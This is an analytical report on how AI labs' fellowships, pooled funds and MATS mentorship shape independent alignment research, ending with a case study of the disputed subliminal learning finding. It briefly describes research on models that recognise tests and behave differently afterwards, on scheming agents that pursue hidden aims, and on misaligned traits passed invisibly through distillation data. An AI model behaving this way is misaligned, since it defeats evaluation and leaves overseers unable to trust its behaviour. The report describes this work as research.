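The fellowship drew criticism on the day OpenAI announced it. OpenAI posted the news on social media at 12:12 pm on 6 April, a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow pointed out the timing. The investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing."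 When The Next Web covered the fellowship that April, it reported that OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims.

The timing is weak evidence about the programme itself. OpenAI could hardly have arranged a host, mentors and an application process in a few hours, although it could have timed the announcement in response to the article.

The Next Web's other, more important criticism is that the fellowship sends outsiders to work on safety at arm's length and does not restore the teams OpenAI has lost. After dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Fellows who use the public interface for five months can't replace employees who can examine a model before its release. If OpenAI drops a topic and a fellow picks it up, the fellow's work counts as diversification,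 but the topic may still get less attention than before.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

OpenAI had almost no opportunity to affect the first round of the Alignment Project, which UK AISI ran. Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. OpenAI announced its contribution on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, just as UK AISI was announcing the awards.

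UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. Sixty projects received funding, about 7% of the applications.

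The criteria conflict, because innovation favours unfamiliar ideas while feasibility and actionability favour ideas reviewers can already imagine working. The field also narrowed geographically, since the winners come from only eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

Even so, The Alignment Project looked for neglected topics from the start. It said when introducing its research agenda that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* organises the agenda by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so that a mathematician or an economist can go straight to questions in their own field. The agenda has two broad goals, to stop AI systems from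 carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. Applicants could also propose other topics, and the institute suggested looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research (a nonprofit AI safety group), but didn't require anyone to follow them.

Two of the funded projects are very different from what labs normally do. The first is Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues' work on mechanism and information design. In most economics, people arrive with their own preferences and memories, and the designer can change only the rules and the information they get. An AI developer can also decide what the system remembers. The project will study this "memory design", including whether deliberately making a system forget can shape its behaviour in ways that have no human equivalent. It will also model how an AI system adapts to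 its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow.

In the second project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers step by step during training to reduce its errors. Many different sets of numbers can fit the training data about equally well, and it's hard to predict which one training will produce. This matters for safety if some of the resulting models behave well only during training. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca have developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, which treats training like the motion of a physical system that doesn't lose energy to friction. The method's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so researchers may be able to predict where training is likely to go.

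Silverstein and Ganguli will first test whether the method works at a meaningful scale. They then want to find out whether its predictability lets them steer training towards a complex, aligned solution rather than a simpler, misaligned one, which is much more speculative. They will also study a change to the model's design that could speed up training and improve performance, so even this project might help labs build more capable models as well as safer ones.

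Other grants also went to theoretical work. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Ben Van Roy to build a general mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system. Another project, led by John Duchi, will study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce its incentive to deceive. This approach differs from that of the leading labs, which are mostly trying to make agents safe.

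But the fund also supports research that a lab could easily have proposed itself. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) announces a two-year grant to study test awareness, a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. A model with this ability might behave well in a safety evaluation and differently afterwards. The grant pays for five full-time researchers, who plan to release benchmarks, probes of the models' inner workings and recipes for making model organisms. Anthropic's fellows also work on model organisms, so the project's methods extend at least one backer's agenda, even though no lab chose the project.

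These six are not a representative sample of the 60 projects, because UK AISI picked three of them to illustrate the portfolio's range and universities or institutes publicised the other three. They show that the fund supports work outside the labs' usual approaches, but not how much of its money goes to such work.

### Did the labs influence the fund?

OpenAI says its contribution let the fund pay for more projects that had already been vetted. The dates support this, since the call closed five months before OpenAI's announcement and the Tübingen researchers publicised their grant nine days before the announcement. OpenAI may have made a private commitment earlier, but it would have needed to do so before July 2025 to influence the call.

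OpenAI supplied just under 21% of the fund, but nearly half of the £12 million the fund had raised since its launch. The average project gets about £450,000, so OpenAI's money would pay for about 12. OpenAI would not choose those projects, because its money was pooled with the other contributions.

The argument from timing doesn't apply to Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, because both had joined by the launch. UK AISI did not state Anthropic's contribution in its announcement, and the published rules don't give the company a vote on proposals. A backer could still have suggested topics informally while UK AISI was writing its agenda, but the agenda includes a lot of complexity theory and economics, which would be an odd result if labs had been pushing for their own priorities.

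Labs could also influence the fund through its expert advisers, who the AI Security Institute says guide its direction and research focus. They include Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Most of the others come from universities, and none of this shows that a lab steered any decision. Bengio is also an adviser, and the fund's support for the nonprofit he founded raises a separate question about conflicts of interest. Reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so he did not necessarily have any part in the award, but it would be useful to know how the fund handled the potential conflict.

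### The second round that has not opened

The Alignment Project was already large for this field at its launch. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares its original £15 million with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy also funds Transformer. The fund's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, but some of its grants cover two years, so that total is not directly comparable with one year of Open Philanthropy's spending.

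In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, however, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason. The institute still expects to run other academic grant programmes. No second round appears to have opened by early October.

This could be a serious problem for researchers in other fields. An economist who spends two years learning about AI alignment needs some prospect of funding afterwards. If labs are the only large funders still taking applications, economists may adapt their next proposals to the labs' interests or go back to economics. Grants from other funders or from UK AISI's later programmes could prevent this, depending on how long the gap in non-lab funding lasts.

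### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is an older pooled fund with several of the same backers, but its grants covered very different topics. The labs and philanthropic partners set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The four companies are also the founding members of the Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety.

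The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, initially managed the fund. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. This change matters for topic control because the main reason to trust a pooled fund is that someone other than the labs decides what to support. The Forum is separate from its members but much closer to them than a government institute is.

The Forum later announced 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, selected from over 100 proposals. It describes the review as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers, so it isn't clear how much of the selection took place under Meridian. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content (text, images or other material made by AI).

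Judging by their titles, the grants fall into these groups:

- Four concern biology or scientific experiments, including automated tests for biosecurity risks at Faculty AI and the detection of engineered proteins that imitate dangerous ones at the California Institute of Technology.
- Three concern cybersecurity. For example, Morgan State University is comparing people's performance in security work with and without AI tools.
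- Two concern groups of AI agents. One of these, at the University of Toronto, looks at how sanctions can regulate the behaviour of such groups.
- Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and FAR.AI is measuring a "safety-adversary gap" in language models.

None of the titles mentions synthetic content. Most of the projects measure how much harm current AI could do or test safeguards against that harm. Labs do this kind of work themselves before they release models, so the fund mostly extends their agendas. The Toronto project is a partial exception, since social scientists have long studied sanctioning but it is a less obvious subject for a lab.

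This doesn't make the grants less useful. One of the fund's aims is to support independent evaluations, which have to cover the same ground as the lab's own to be comparable. If Anthropic finds that its model gives little help to a would-be bioterrorist, a second measurement by people outside Anthropic is useful because it tests the same thing. Control over the results matters most here, and a wider range of topics wouldn't secure it.

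The two pooled funds show that having several backers and an outside manager does not guarantee unusual research. UK AISI organised its call around academic disciplines and looked for underrated areas, while the AI Safety Fund organised its calls mainly around dangers that labs already test for. The Forum says it will spend the fund's remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that target urgent bottlenecks. This may be a sensible use of a few million dollars, but it leaves little for researchers who think the field has misunderstood the problem.

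### OpenAI's case for "uncorrelated" research

When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, it called for "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" outside the labs, because nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will last. Mia Glaese, one of its vice-presidents of research, also called for independent teams to test different assumptions.

Suppose, for illustration, that today's dominant methods have a 30% chance of not working on much more capable systems, and that ten teams all rely on them. If the methods fail, all ten teams fail, and an eleventh team using the same methods would not help. If the eleventh team instead tries an unrelated approach with only a 10% chance of working, the chance that every approach fails drops from 30% to 27% (0.3 × 0.9). So an approach that will probably fail can be worth more than another good team on the main one.

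But this assumes that the first ten teams are certain to succeed if their methods can work at all. They might run out of time or people, and then an eleventh team on the main approach could add more than three percentage points. The case for uncorrelated research is therefore stronger the more researchers the main approach already has. It also depends on finding approaches that are independent. An economist and a machine-learning researcher may use different methods and still both assume that a future AI system will pursue stable goals.

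OpenAI's earlier grants only partly fit this argument. The Fast Grants brought in new people but directed them first to the Superalignment team's own questions. In 2023 OpenAI said explicitly that it wanted help with a particular problem, and it would be unfair to judge those grants by a standard it set itself more than two years later. The AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI also backs, mostly supports evaluations that labs already care about.

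The Safety Fellowship is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's case for independent research, which the company made less than seven weeks before announcing the fellowship. OpenAI told prospective fellows that it was especially interested in "empirically grounded" work, but in February it had praised "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas". Fellows also work closely with OpenAI mentors, who are likely to share many of the company's assumptions.

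OpenAI could reply that it needs both kinds of programme, with the fellowship for research that benefits from a lab's help and the Alignment Project for everything else. That division is reasonable, but the fellowship's terms don't fit it very well. OpenAI's main argument for doing research inside labs is access to frontier models and large amounts of compute. But its fellows get a modest compute budget and credits for the public interface, and the Alignment Project can offer its grantees cloud computing and interface credits too. The fellowship mainly adds mentors, who may well improve the research but also make it more likely to resemble OpenAI's own.

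OpenAI's spending doesn't show which kind of research it values more. Its $7.5 million grant would pay for about 50 fellows at $150,000 each, so a small pilot would cost much less, but OpenAI hasn't announced the cohort's size. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the company has also funded think tanks to study AI's economic and social effects, though those grants have a different purpose from alignment research.

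In February OpenAI also wrote that the field benefits from "sustained investment" in independent research. So far it has announced one contribution to the Alignment Project, for a round that had already closed to applicants. A researcher with an uncorrelated idea who missed the September 2025 deadline can't apply to the fund now. They would have to look elsewhere or adapt the idea into one that a mentor at a lab might want to supervise.

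## Training programmes run by others, with mentors from the labs

A lab can also influence outside research without paying for it, by letting its employees mentor in a programme that another organisation runs. The main example is MATS. Its summer 2026 cohort in Berkeley and London was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

### Who pays for MATS

The labs give MATS very little money. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures, a closely linked foundation. No lab is listed as a cash donor for 2024 or 2025. The labs gave compute credits and free access to their products, which MATS values at $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. These gifts total just over 1%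 of the cash MATS received in 2025.

MATS could therefore replace the labs' credits fairly easily, but not their mentors. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, explained in a reply to Thomas-Walters that mentors are unpaid volunteers and that they, not the fellows, are the programme's "main client". Because MATS relies on volunteers, it can't easily tell them what to study.

The arrangement is also cheap for the labs. MATS offers its winter 2027 fellows a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for compute, and free housing and food. When a fellow works with an Anthropic researcher, philanthropists cover these costs and Anthropic contributes some of the researcher's time. A fellow in Anthropic's own programme costs the company roughly $125,000 over four months.

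### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

In *MATS mentor selection*, Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd describe a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose the mentors, mentors choose the fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS invited about 30 people to advise it, and 12 were available. They came from nonprofits, think tanks, grantmakers and the labs' own safety teams.

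Eighty-seven researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take only 80. MATS generally accepted the applicants its advisers rated at least 7 out of 10 on average. It also took some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected the advisers had biases.

Those extra places are important for unusual research. Suppose two advisers give an unusual proposal 9 and two give it 3, while all four give a conventional proposal 7. The conventional proposal makes the usual cut-off, but the unusual one averages 6 and misses it, even though two experts think it is excellent. MATS can still give it one of the extra places.

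Lab employees had some influence over this process but were far from controlling it. A larger share of accepted mentors than of applicants worked on evaluations, oversight and control, and a smaller share worked on interpretability. Labs work on all of these topics, so the shift isn't evidence that the advisers favoured the labs' topics. One reader of Filan and Kidd's account objected that such totals mean little to outsiders and asked MATS to name the mentors.

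Longterm Wiki's *MATS Program Mentor Directory*, a March 2026 copy of MATS's public directory, includes Nicholas Carlini and Samuel Marks, whom Anthropic also lists as potential mentors for its own fellowship. A mentor can thus find help with the same agenda through both programmes, and Anthropic pays only for its own.

Fellows pass through a longer filter. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers. An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data describes how a language model removed the weakest applications and then graded the rest. In the track for experimental research, each applicant got a combined score:

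score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research skills score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant, before adding up the total. An applicant with 8 out of 10 on everything before this adjustment would total 8 with directly relevant experience and 6.4 with distant experience. Only the top 600 or so applicants went on to the mentors, so the adjustment could easily decide whether a mentor saw an application.

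The multiplier is a reasonable way to predict who will be productive in ten weeks, but it counts against people from distant fields, who are the most likely to bring unfamiliar methods. In summer 2026, this formula narrowed the pool before mentors ranked the finalists, although Kidd describes mentors as the arbiters of who gets in.

### Who proposes the project

In summer 2026, a group of mentors from several organisations shared one application and called themselves the "megastream". Anthropic ran a pitch session at the start, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere proposed projects. Fellows could also pitch their own ideas, and had about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. Whoever had pitched a project became its primary mentor and had the main say over its milestones.

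For autumn, MATS calls almost the same arrangement the "Anthropic Stream" and no longer mentions pitches from other organisations. This may just be an administrative change, since Redwood's researchers can mentor in their own stream. But fellows who join now probably hear fewer ideas from outside Anthropic at the session where they choose from the pitches.

Other mentors in the autumn cohort have quite different rules:

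| Autumn 2026 stream | How a fellow gets a project |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Stream | Mentors pitch, and fellows can pitch too; fellows state preferences after a week of trials |
| Scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers' aims | Mentors set the direction |
| Defensive cybersecurity | Mentors assign the direction; fellows choose their tactics |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit | Mentor and fellow choose together, within ARC's research goals |
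| AI for biosecurity | Fellow chooses within or near the mentor's themes; mentor must agree |
| Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose economic and political power to AI | Fellow sharpens one of three proposals or brings a new one; mentors must approve it |

Some mentors on this list are more controlling than Anthropic's researchers. A fellow in the cybersecurity stream gets one direction, while a fellow in the Anthropic Stream can choose among many projects. However, the mentors' pitches in the Anthropic Stream all come from colleagues at one company who know each other's work. A fellow there may find only ideas that Anthropic's researchers would have thought of anyway, unless the fellow persuades a mentor to accept their own pitch.

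The biosecurity and disempowerment mentors leave the most room for new questions, though they keep a veto. The biosecurity mentor invites ideas he or she has not yet considered, and the disempowerment mentors expect the best work to come from fellows who follow their own research taste.

### Topics inside and outside the lab-led streams

MATS's summary of the summer cohort gives the total number of mentors but doesn't break it down by employer. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, its call for applicants, named 11 organisations that supplied mentors. Three are labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and one is a government body, UK AISI. The others are nonprofits, think tanks and smaller companies, and none is a university. These are only examples, however, and Anthropic may supply many more mentors than, say, RAND.

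The table covers the 15 autumn 2026 streams that MATS describes on its cohort and strategy-track pages, as of October 2026.

| Research area | Streams | Streams that carry a lab's name |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on language models | 2 | 1 |
| Mathematical explanation of neural networks | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 4 | 0 |
| Forecasting, strategy and institutions | 7 | 0 |
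| **Total** | **15** | **1** |

These numbers understate the labs' role. More than half of the entries come from the strategy track, and the Anthropic Stream has a group of mentors, while many other streams have only one or two. MATS also has autumn mentors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, though neither company's name is on any of the 15 streams.

The Anthropic Stream's topics, which range from scalable oversight to model welfare, are almost the same as those of Anthropic's own safety fellowship. In summer, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind both led streams on interpretability. Although the topics differ, all of this is research on AI models themselves, mostly by experiment.

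Some mentors outside the labs work on the same problems, such as scheming and cybersecurity. Others work on questions with no obvious place in a lab's technical safety research. One MATS stream in *Strategy and Forecasting* is about how the US Congress could keep overseeing an executive branch that AI has made much faster. Another is about extending public choice theory, the economics of political decisions, to a world in which machine minds compete with people. A biosecurity stream covers how to stockpile protective equipment and build shelters against engineered pathogens.

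MATS as a whole probably widens the range of topics new safety researchers study, mainly through mentors who don't work at labs. Mentors from the labs mostly extend their employers' agendas. The overall effect depends on how many fellows join each stream, and the 15 descriptions don't include those numbers.

A single lab employee can have a large effect. Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, roughly one in seven of the 446 people MATS had trained before its summer 2026 cohort. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025), he reported that seven people he had mentored were doing interpretability research at frontier labs.

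Conmy, one of the seven, now leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind, mentors his own MATS stream, and interviews applicants from Nanda's selection round whom Nanda can't take. Both men are well qualified to teach interpretability, and Conmy had published on it before Nanda mentored him. But when fellows get jobs at the lab and help choose the next fellows, they also perpetuate its research agenda.

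Like the labs, Coefficient Giving has concentrated influence over MATS. It is by far the programme's largest funder, and its staff can also shape projects as mentors. Among ten mentors whose biographies MATS publishes for autumn, most of them in biosecurity, three work at Coefficient Giving and none works at a frontier lab. Coefficient Giving's interests differ from a lab's, but a researcher who disagreed with both would have few other places to go.

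### What the alumni figures can and cannot show

MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In 2025, *Apply to MATS 9.0* reported 80% for pre-2025 alumni. The newer figure includes people who finished in 2025, so the drop may only mean that recent fellows need time to find jobs.

Neither figure gives the share who went to labs. According to the 2025 announcement, more than 200 alumni were at "Anthropic, GoogleDeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more", a list that mixes companies, nonprofits and a government institute. Anthropic does publish hiring figures for its own fellowship.

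MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The unsigned analysis of the data gives no response rate, but MATS had trained more than 450 people by then, so the rate would be at most about 27% if it invited all of them. The survey was voluntary, and the analysis warns that the sample leans towards engaged and successful alumni.

The same analysis has a column headed "frontier lab", with figures from 50% to 100% for different cohorts, but it doesn't define the term. The figure for one group of 18 people is 100%, which can hardly mean that all 18 worked at labs. The column is therefore not reliable evidence of where alumni go.

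Most fellows who stayed on after the spring 2024 MATS cohort wanted to work at a frontier lab, but *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and had done so by December 2024. The labs have grown a lot since then, so the odds may be better now. Even if labs hire few fellows, the hope of a job can affect what fellows work on.

The main published evidence of the programme's effect on careers is the alumni survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), which had a response rate of 46%. Among the respondents who reported on a publication, 78% thought it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining those two answers makes the result look stronger, because someone who answers "possibly" is claiming very little.

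The share of alumni working in AI safety doesn't show how many researchers MATS added to the field, and alumni have to guess what they would have done without it. Suppose 75 out of 100 alumni work in AI safety. If 70 of them would have done so anyway, MATS added five researchers, and if only 30 would have, it added 45.

Thomas-Walters suspects the true effect is nearer the low end. She notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen would probably have entered the field anyway. Kidd replies that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety work sooner. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These figures are also self-reported, although other researchers could compare how soon alumni found jobs with how soon applicants who narrowly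 missed a place did.

If Thomas-Walters is right, MATS may affect what people study more than whether they enter the field. Someone already determined to work on AI safety might spend their first year on model organisms instead of the economics of AI because a mentor pitched a good project. The alumni figures don't show whether this happens, because they cover jobs and publications but not research topics.

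The 2025 survey gives some idea of why fellows would want to please their mentors. Thirty-two respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with getting them a reference from their mentor. A mentor who works at a lab can therefore help a fellow's career even if that lab never hires the fellow.

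### One workspace for two labs' fellows

Constellation helps to run both Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships. It manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's and handles enquiries for OpenAI's, and fellows from both can work in its Berkeley building. It also runs its own fellowship, Astra.

It isn't clear how much Constellation decides. Managing interviews might mean only scheduling them, or also judging the candidates. If the same staff screened applicants for several programmes by similar standards, someone with an unusual background could be rejected from several of them for the same reason. The labs' public descriptions don't show whether this happens.

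The effect of sharing a building also has to be inferred. Fellows who eat lunch together will probably hear about the same new results, try the same tools and come to see the same problems as urgent. That would make the two labs' programmes more alike, whereas OpenAI's case for uncorrelated research depends on teams differing.

But a shared building could also make each programme less insular. An OpenAI fellow might hear from an Anthropic fellow that a popular method doesn't work, months before anyone publishes the failure. Fellows might be franker with someone at the next desk than with a mentor who could offer them a job. Newcomers with nobody nearby to argue with may follow their mentor more closely.

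Both labs let fellows work remotely, so a researcher could compare the topics of fellows in Berkeley with those of fellows elsewhere. Because remote fellows have mentors from the same labs, the comparison would help separate the effect of the place from that of the mentor. It would be imperfect, since people who choose to move to Berkeley may already be more interested in the topics popular there.

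### Does the field need the labs' mentors?

The most serious objection to lab mentors in programmes like MATS is that nobody involved has both a reason and the power to question a project's topic. The mentor wants the project done, the fellow wants a good reference, and MATS needs the mentor to come back next year. MATS's funders may see high job placement rates and many publications, which lab mentors are well placed to deliver. Philanthropic money can therefore support a lab's research agenda even if everyone acts in good faith and no one at the lab asks for it.

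Kidd answers that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and that wasting the best mentors' time would be a serious loss when advanced AI may be only a few years away. He adds that MATS deliberately picks some mentors for diversity in each round. On this view, a promising newcomer learns more from an experienced mentor at a lab than from someone with a more original agenda who has never supervised a good paper, and can change topic later.

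This argument is a good one when the research involves experiments on large language models, because lab researchers see new problems early and know which methods have already failed. It would be hard to replace Nanda with an equally experienced interpretability researcher who had no connection to a lab. If lab employees stopped mentoring, many of their fellows might get less guidance without finding better research questions.

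MATS had plenty of people willing to mentor. In winter 2024–25, they asked for nearly three times as many fellows as it had room for. MATS was short of mentors whom its advisers rated highly, but the advisers could have been wrong about some of those they turned down. MATS could check this by comparing the outcomes of fellows whose mentors were chosen for diversity with those of fellows whose mentors were chosen on ratings alone.

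The argument from experience is also much weaker outside technical research. Lab employees have no special advantage in supervising work on congressional oversight, nuclear strategy or protective equipment, and the mentors MATS has found for such topics mostly come from outside the labs. These streams can grow without the labs' help, as long as Coefficient Giving or another funder keeps paying for them.

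## The subliminal learning paper, from fellowship project to disputed finding

One project from Anthropic's fellowship introduced subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a trait from training data generated by another model, even though the data has no visible connection to the trait. Programme rules show only who could have chosen the research question, but we can follow what became of it fairly easily because other researchers have spent more than a year repeating the experiment and arguing about the results.

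### The experiment

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get a cheaper version of the teacher. Researchers call this distillation. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and six co-authors tested whether a student also picks up traits that its teacher's outputs never mention. They released a preprint in July 2025 and published the study in *Nature* in April 2026.

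The experiment begins with a teacher model that has a trait, such as a love of cats. Researchers can produce the trait with a system prompt, an instruction the model reads before every request. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Next they fine-tune the student model on the remaining lists, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of data. The student usually starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about cats. Finally, the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, wording the question in dozens of ways.

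Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the student's output included the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher generated code instead of numbers. More worryingly, a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

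A company that screened those lists for harmful content would have found nothing to remove. Hollinsworth of FAR.AI said in Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that the largest AI companies are more likely to pass on bad behaviour this way by accident than through misuse.

Cloud and his co-authors found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. They also showed mathematically that it should be expected when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student (described in Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*). Roughly, the two models are so alike internally that training the student to imitate the teacher on one subject also moves it towards the teacher on others. Draganov and colleagues have since transferred traits between different models by using a broader range of requests, so Anthropic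 overstates the limit when it writes on its programme page that the effect "only occurs" with a shared base model.

### Whose question it was

Anthropic credits the project to Cloud and Le, the paper's first two authors, with mentors including Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, director of the nonprofit Truthful AI. The preprint came out three months before the fellowship's second round began, so Cloud and Le were almost certainly in the pilot cohort.

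Mentors normally pitch the projects, so the idea probably came from one of them. But the public record doesn't show which one, and a fellow could have noticed the effect while working on something else.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the question came from Evans. Earlier in 2025, he had published two papers on unexpected things that models learn from fine-tuning, one of which found that training on a narrow task could make a model misaligned much more broadly. Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley worked on both papers and James Chua on one, and all three also co-wrote the subliminal learning paper. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning as follow-up work to the paper on narrow training. The question may therefore have come at least as much from Evans's group as from Anthropic.

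Anthropic lists the project under model organisms, one of its original research areas. The label fits the misaligned teacher better than the rest of the study, since the main finding is about training data. If Evans or a fellow proposed the question, Anthropic paid for an idea from outside the company, which readers can't tell from the label. The project looks more like an extension of Anthropic's own agenda if Marks proposed it, though that also depends on what his colleagues were working on at the time.

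The reported affiliations could also easily lead readers to take the paper for an in-house Anthropic study with some outside help. Live Science describes Cloud as a researcher at Anthropic, and IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* attributes the study to researchers from Anthropic, UC Berkeley and Truthful AI.

The fellows could do this work without a lab's internal systems. They got their most reliable results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's public interface. Anthropic therefore paid for a study whose strongest evidence concerns a competitor's models. The fellows also used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with less consistent results. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its interface fine-tunes a model, so outsiders have difficulty explaining the strongest results. Most later research has used open models.

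### Does it depend on the training method?

Many of those later studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, or weight matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is, trains two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

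The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the change. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000, or 0.4% as many. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

Nief and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, tested whether subliminal learning depends on the rank. In most of their experiments, they generated six sets of 10,000 number lists and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. Cloud and his co-authors had used only rank 8 for their open models and found the effect for four animals. The Chicago team found it for several more animals at higher ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect typically rose with rank, then fell, and it disappeared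 under full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often student models trained with that prompt named wolves when their teacher favored wolves. Before training, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

| LoRA rank | Tested with the same Qwen prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
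|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 16.8% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 16.8% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 15.5% | 10.7% |

The last two columns barely change with rank, so they probably show how often the model names wolves under those prompts anyway. Using the same prompt in training and testing did not guarantee a strong effect, though. The rate reached 97.9% with the ChatGPT prompt in both, but peaked at 19.9% with an empty prompt in both.

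The team then switched LoRA's changes on and off at individual words. Most of the preference for cats or eagles came back when the changes were active only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and hardly any did when they were active everywhere else. The student's preference seems to be tied to words that appeared in every training example. This makes the effect fragile, as Nief and colleagues argue, but it also means that a tester who uses a different prompt could miss a bad trait.

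*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect under full fine-tuning, in three open models. If both teams were right, the risk would be much smaller for developers who train all of a model's weights.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a LessWrong post, disputes this. It reproduces the rise and fall using Nief and colleagues' learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is during training. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, low ranks also passed on the trait, so the rising half of the curve had come from the training settings. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed to pass it on with 10,000 examples. With 250,000 examples, every LoRA rank passed it on, and full fine-tuning approached the same strength as the data grew to a million examples.

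Training longer on the same lists did not make up for having fewer distinct ones. Forty passes through 10,000 lists produced a weaker effect than two passes through 25,800. The 10,000 lists came from Blank and colleagues' public dataset, which was less varied than it should have been because the code used the same random seed for every request.

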